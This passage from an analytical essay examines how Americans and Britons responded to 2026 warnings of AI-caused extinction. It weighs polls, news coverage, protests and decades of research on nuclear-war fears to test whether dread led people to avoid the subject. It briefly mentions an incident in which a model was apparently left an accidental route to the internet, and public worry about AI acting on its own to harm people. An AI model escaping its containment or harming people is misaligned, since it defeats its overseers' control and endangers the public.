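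Dread does not easily explain the divide between liberals and conservatives, since extinction would kill both. Conservatives may have followed Trump, which would fit Bénabou's prediction that denial spreads downwards from leaders. But they could also have followed him because they trusted his judgement, without any wish to protect their feelings.

People's views on policy were consistent with serious but not overwhelming worry. When *Politico*'s pollsters offered two options, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and that most were worried about AI models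 acting on their own to harm people.

Disbelief seems to have been a minority view. About half of *Politico*'s respondents thought the AI leaders meant their warnings, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

Not every answer can be taken literally, though. If 17 percent of American adults really thought humanity was almost certain to be destroyed, that would be about 45 million people. Some respondents in online polls click without reading carefully, and others choose the strongest answer to express annoyance with AI companies.

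Testing for the ostrich effect requires measuring attention, which none of these polls did. Annenberg could come close by asking its panel again how much they had heard about AI. It already knows how each person felt in the summer, so it could check whether the most pessimistic people reported a smaller increase than others. A smaller increase would be some evidence that they had avoided the subject.

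### What people did

Published opinion figures say little about what people actually read or did, and evidence of behaviour is thinner.

The supply of news rose. The BBC interviewed Coxon, and CBS, the *Guardian*, Axios and Vox all covered the warnings. Lambert wrote on 10 September that talk of mass extinction had spread further than even seasoned commentators would have predicted. He attributed this to fear being the simplest story, "the one people cannot look away from". The avoidance hypothesis predicts the opposite, but Lambert's explanation is consistent with Robertson and colleagues' finding that negative headlines attracted slightly more clicks.

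But Lambert works in AI, wrote two days after the resignation and gave no audience figures. The amount of coverage also reflects what editors chose to publish, which is only a rough guide to what people chose to read. Records from a newspaper's website would be better evidence. If avoidance were common, many readers would have opened the first article and skipped the later ones, more than after an equally big story that was not frightening. This comparison is essential because boredom would also reduce the number who came back.

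Web searches would be useful for the same reason. Trippenbach and colleagues reported in 2025 that few people searched for "AI extinction" even after well-publicised warnings, but none of those warnings had as much publicity as Coxon's.

SmarterArticles argues that the public did nothing. It describes people reading Hubinger's estimate and opening a chatbot within the hour, and calls the turnout at one march the most exact measure of the gap between belief and action. About 300 people, equivalent to one in 30,000 of London's nine million residents, marched through King's Cross past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the organisers, described it as the largest protest ever held specifically on AI safety.

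The march took place on 28 February 2026, more than six months before the warnings. It shows that few people were willing to protest then, not how anyone responded to Coxon or Hubinger. SmarterArticles published its essay on 12 October, barely five weeks after the resignation, and a mass movement would usually take longer to organise. Protest turnout is also a poor measure of how many people are worried, because only a tiny fraction of those who worry about healthcare or the cost of living regularly march about them.

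Using a chatbot is also weak evidence of indifference, because one person's boycott would do almost nothing to reduce the danger and would deprive that person of a useful tool. AI use had already fallen before the warnings. Annenberg found that the share of Americans who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 percent in spring 2026 to 21 percent in summer, while the share who used it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent. School and university holidays may explain part of this decline.

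Politicians responded more visibly than the public. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules to prevent grave harm. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted it because they had announced it on 3 September. Comparing how many letters and calls members of Congress received about AI in August and in late September would show whether voters were pushing them to act.

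The clearest change in public opinion during 2026 was growing opposition to local data centres. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. Opposition rose by about as much among people who answered both times, so the rise did not come from a change in who took part. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise (it was 42 percent and then 39 percent, a difference within the margin of error). People can therefore become engaged with AI quite quickly without becoming more pessimistic about it in general. Residents can also try to stop a planned data centre at a local meeting.

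The congressional elections of November 2026 followed the same pattern. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. WilmerHale does not list extinction among these campaign issues. The publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It adds that groups campaigning for AI safety did well, while the industry's groups did poorly.

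"Weak engagement" therefore no longer describes well how Americans respond to AI as a whole. By the end of 2026 most of them had heard a good deal about it, wanted it to slow down and had seen candidates campaign on it. The term still seems to describe how they respond to the danger of extinction. Many say they are worried about it, but there is little sign that they rank it highly or act on it. The best evidence on how they rank it dates from June, before the warnings, so their ranking may have changed without any pollster having repeated the question.

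On balance, the evidence suggests that people turned towards the subject in September rather than away from it. Coverage grew, and politicians joined the discussion. Some people could still have turned away while total attention rose, just as some savers avoided their accounts in 2008 while others checked them more often.

Almost all of this evidence is American. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that the warnings, or at least the period around them, had a similar effect, and the London march is the best-documented protest. Comparable polls from other countries are scarce. People in Japan and Bulgaria differ greatly in how often they avoid the news, so they may not have reacted to Coxon's resignation, if they heard of it, as Americans did.

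## Other explanations for weak engagement and how much avoidance can account for

Most people who worry that AI could end humanity do not treat it as a priority, and dread is only one possible reason. Research on nuclear war is useful here because psychologists and pollsters have been studying how people live with that danger since 1945.

### Little to gain from knowing or acting

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one person's knowledge hardly ever changes what a government does. If the better of two candidates would leave a voter $1,000 better off, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the election, working out which candidate is better is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. This rational inattention should lead people to ignore AI policy about as much as other national issues, whether or not the subject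 frightens them.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of Americans. The typical person expected to die in a nuclear war, but did nothing to prevent one beyond telling pollsters that they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. Fiske points out that most people do almost nothing political except vote, whatever the issue. So inaction on AI needs a special explanation only if people do less about AI than about other problems that worry them equally.

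Someone who feels powerless is more pessimistic than Downs's voter, because she thinks that even many citizens acting together would achieve nothing. This belief seems to have influenced how people responded to the threat of nuclear war. Antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger opinions than other people, but they thought about the subject often and believed that citizens could prevent a war. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent a war but that they could live through it. They thought war was relatively likely, yet did not report being worried. Most of this evidence is correlational, so activists may also have gained their confidence from taking part in protests.

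Powerlessness can cause avoidance, as Witte's model of fear appeals predicts, but it can also keep people from acting even when they don't avoid the subject. One survey that Fiske cites identified a group of "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent but reported little anxiety. They would have had little reason to avoid the subject.

Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes a study of American high-school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman, covering 1975 to 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics than other students, while those who thought annihilation was likely were less so on both counts. If worry drove people away from the subject, the frequent worriers should have withdrawn. However, students who had pushed the thought away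 would not have reported frequent worry, so some avoiders may have been counted among the unworried.

### Disbelief and distrust

Some people ignore the warnings because they have considered them and found them unconvincing. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but objects that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of 10 percent. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident, which Ball sees as a security failure. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In his other article, Ball writes that the real objection to the industry's claims is about how it frames AI, not the probabilities.

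Ball had to study the warnings to make these objections, whether or not they are right. Other sceptics use arguments that require less knowledge of the warnings. An article in UnHerd (2026) argues that humanity has survived plagues, famines, ice ages and nuclear bombs, so extinction by AI seems unlikely. This is a reason for doubt, though not a very good one, because any species able to look back on its record must have survived so far, however great the risks it faced.

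In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract guests' arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, while Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require software that never has bugs.

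So at least some people who disbelieve the warnings give reasoned arguments. But podcast guests are not typical of the public, and people can make a good argument because they want to feel safe. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argued as they did.

Other people distrust those who give the warnings. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that companies seeking vast investments benefit if people think their product is immensely powerful. He accepts that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, and that the risk can still be real.

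*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, describes how repeated false alarms and boasts could gradually make people less willing to believe such claims. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and about fifteen years ago Elon Musk said that a man would walk on Mars within ten. Someone who remembers such predictions may ignore the next one without feeling any dread.

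Distrust does not stop most people from worrying, though. Quinnipiac's 74 percent who distrusted the companies' leaders and the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival must overlap by at least 47 percent of the public, or about 64 percent of the concerned people. Distrust may even increase concern, since a dangerous technology is more alarming when people distrust those who control it.

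It can also be a reason to get involved. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. People can agree with that without first deciding whether AI will kill everyone.

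The best evidence that distrust weakens the warnings comes from Engagious's focus groups, where conservatives dismissed warnings from AI executives but took an account of a real incident seriously. If distrust explains why people don't read warnings, more of them should read the same warning when it comes from a source they trust. A trusted source wouldn't have that effect if the cause is dread, and it might even put more people off, because a credible warning is more upsetting.

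### Distance and more pressing worries

In a discussion of *The Argument*'s poll, Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that AI's dangers remain theoretical to voters until they affect voters' own lives. They noted that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compared this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. Extinction fits this pattern poorly because nobody could respond afterward. A smaller disaster might still make the danger feel real, and Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to do so.

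Nuclear war also felt distant. When researchers asked Americans to describe a nuclear war, their answers contained about twice as much abstract content, such as "utter destruction", as concrete content, such as buildings on fire. Activists had more detailed and concrete images of it.

The 1983 film *The Day After*, which Powell says 100 million people watched, was a large test of whether a vivid picture could change this. Fiske found dozens of studies of its effects, which consistently showed that Americans thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks. This was true even of people who had not seen the film, probably because it received so much coverage. But the film did not change people's views on arms control or their belief that they could influence events, and it did not produce a flood of letters to Congress. Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mainly for information. These studies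 offer little support for Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that the film mobilised the public.

The broadcast's large audience is hard to explain if most people avoid frightening accounts of mass death. But in one survey, people were far less likely after the broadcast to say they put the threat of nuclear war out of their minds, which implies that many had been doing so before. They may have dreaded the thought or had other things to think about.

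Powell argues that Americans weighed nuclear war against more immediate concerns such as unemployment. Expectations of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were falling when the film appeared, despite the publicity. A family facing redundancy may likewise pay little attention to a danger that might arrive in ten years, or never. If this explains weak engagement with AI, people should pay more attention to the risk of extinction when their jobs and incomes are secure.

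Each of these explanations predicts something that avoidance does not:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What avoidance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rational inattention | People skip AI warnings as often as equally useful articles on dull subjects | They skip the warnings more |
| Considered disbelief | Good new evidence persuades some sceptics to take an interest | Better evidence of danger makes them look away |
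| Distrust of the messengers | More people read a warning from a source they trust | A trusted source makes no difference or puts people off |
| Distance from daily life | A vivid incident close to home draws attention | The incident makes people look away |
| More pressing worries | People follow AI risk more when their finances improve | Better finances make little difference |
| Powerlessness | People may follow the news but do not act until they see something that would work | People stop following the news |

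### What people leave out of surveys

Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, faced almost the same puzzle as researchers face with AI. People seldom named nuclear war when answering an open survey question about important problems. They might have been denying a danger too terrible to think about, or nuclear war might have had low salience, meaning that other problems came to mind first.

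Changing the question helps to separate denial from low salience. Someone in denial about a danger should leave it out however the pollster phrases the question, while someone who merely thinks of other things first should mention it when the question directs her attention to it. The 1986 study showed that changing the format could change people's answers, which fits low salience better than denial.

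Jon Krosnick, one of its authors, later helped run the same kind of test on climate change. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, randomly assigned each of 906 American adults one of four questions. Of those asked to name the most important problem facing the country today, 49 percent named the economy or unemployment and 1 percent named global warming or the environment. Of those asked which future problem would be worst for the world if nobody tried to stop it, the figures were 10 percent and 25 percent.

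Another experiment with 3,486 people tested each wording change separately. Asking about the world instead of the country raised mentions of global warming or the environment by about 10 percentage points. Asking about the future instead of today added about 6 points, and the phrase "if nothing is done to stop it" added about 2.

Avoidance had not stopped these people from naming climate change. The usual question had just directed them to something else. *The Argument*'s figure of 6 percent who ranked AI among their top two issues may understate concern about extinction in the same way, because voters tend to answer such questions with present problems. But the new wording does not bring up every danger. In the 2009 experiment, mentions of nuclear weapons rose only from 0 to 2 percent. Thirty years after the nuclear war study, the FrameWorks Institute was still looking for ways to make the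 subject salient in *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016).

Pollsters could put the future version of the question to voters who say that extinction is likely. If most of them named AI, the low ranking would be due more to the question than to the voters. If few did, low salience, avoidance and a loosely held belief would all remain possible explanations.

The question-wording test is evidence against strong denial, in which people cannot bring the danger to mind, but not against the milder habit of preferring not to dwell on it. A person can name climate change when an interviewer asks and still skip an article about it.

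Some therapists thought that people feared nuclear war more than surveys could detect, because they met patients who were very afraid of it. Fiske replied that those patients were not typical and that nobody knew whether their fears were widespread. She also warned researchers and activists not to assume that everyone shared their sense of urgency and must be suppressing it. The same warning applies to campaigners who think about AI extinction every day and assume that anyone who doesn't is in denial.

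Fiske illustrates how hard it is to tell denial from adaptation by describing a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying, about the same odds that Pittsburgh residents gave of a nuclear war in their lifetimes. The friend believed she could do nothing about her odds, seldom worried and went on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and adaptable, and others said she was denying reality.

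### How much avoidance could explain

*The Argument*'s poll can help identify where avoidance could be at work. Of every 100 voters, about 2 thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues, and 25 thought it likely but did not rank AI that high. Another 4 ranked AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, and 69 did neither.

Avoidance could have acted early among the 69. A voter might have skipped every article that could have convinced her, or talked herself out of a belief she found unbearable. But she might equally never have heard the argument, or heard it and found it weak. The poll cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and no one knows how many of the 69 would think extinction likely if they had read more.

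The 25 are more informative. If their answers are sincere, they already know and believe the warnings' central claim, so ignorance and disbelief cannot explain why they rank AI low. Distrust of AI companies cannot explain much either, because these respondents believe the claim regardless of who made it. Avoidance could still explain the low ranking, but only if it came after exposure, such as skipping later articles or refusing to dwell on what one already believes. Rational inattention, distance, more pressing worries or powerlessness could also explain it.

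Timing may also explain weak engagement. As Jain reports it, the statement about extinction gave no date. A voter who expects AI to end humanity in 300 years has no special reason to rank it above paying her rent.

Based on the poll alone, avoidance could explain anywhere from none to all of these 25 voters. Other evidence hardly narrows the range. Avoidance requires some expected distress, and 23 percent of Americans told YouGov that advances in AI made them feel scared. Even if only those people could be avoiders, they could make up as many as 23 of the 25.

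Comparisons with other kinds of avoidance don't help much. In Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' email experiment, having a losing stock could explain at most about 5 in every 74 refusals. At that rate, avoidance would account for about 2 of the 25 voters. About 93 percent of people at high risk of Huntington's disease don't take the genetic test. If dread were the reason in every case, and AI were similar, avoidance would account for about 23 of the 25. AI extinction is unlike either a share price or a genetic test, so there is little reason to prefer either figure or a number halfway between them.

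Even a count of the people who avoid the subject would not show how much of the weak engagement is due to avoidance, because many of them will have other reasons as well. Suppose that 10 of the 25 turn away from AI news because it upsets them, but 7 of those 10 would rank healthcare and the cost of living higher anyway. Avoidance then makes the difference for only 3. Its contribution is the number of people who would behave differently if the subject no longer upset them, and only an experiment could measure that well.

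A better survey could at least reduce the upper limit by asking the voters who think extinction is likely how they expect to feel when reading about it, whether they have skipped such articles, and when they think extinction might happen. If only a third expected to feel upset, for example, avoidance could explain at most about 8 of the 25, provided people can predict and report their feelings. An experiment that paid people to read a warning could help establish a lower limit if some still refused.

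The poll also measures how people rank issues, not whether they have acted on AI, for example by writing to a representative. Avoidance could therefore matter either more or less for what people do than for how they rank issues.

### Belief or mood

All of this assumes that voters who call extinction likely believe it roughly as they believe that winter will be cold. They may instead be using the question to say that AI makes them uneasy, or that they dislike the companies building it. In that case there may be no gap between belief and action to explain, because people seldom reorganise their lives over unease or dislike.

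Jerusalem Demsas, the editor-in-chief of *The Argument*, makes a related point when she argues that opinion on AI is still forming and "nothing is stable or stagnant". Diamond and Bachman's study gives another reason for caution, because the students who thought annihilation likely were also more likely to feel worthless, cut off from their communities and dissatisfied with life. Their forecasts may have partly reflected a generally bleak outlook.

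But the nuclear research also shows that the gap can exist when opinion is settled. Americans' beliefs about nuclear war changed very little in the four decades before Fiske's review, and about 77 percent supported a mutual freeze, yet hardly any acted. Averages can stay steady while individuals change their minds, though, and a person can repeat an opinion for years without thinking hard about it.

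Pollsters could check whether people mean their answers about AI extinction by asking the same voters again a month later. They could also ask how likely people think extinction is within 20 years, and then whether they expect to draw a pension in 25 years. Someone who called extinction almost certain but still expected the pension probably didn't mean the first answer literally.

If, say, half of the 25 voters were expressing a mood rather than a firm belief, only 12 or 13 would be failing to act on a firm belief. The number who might be avoiding the subject would not fall by half, because avoidance depends on how people expect the news to make them feel. A voter with no settled view on extinction can still find articles about it upsetting and leave them unread.
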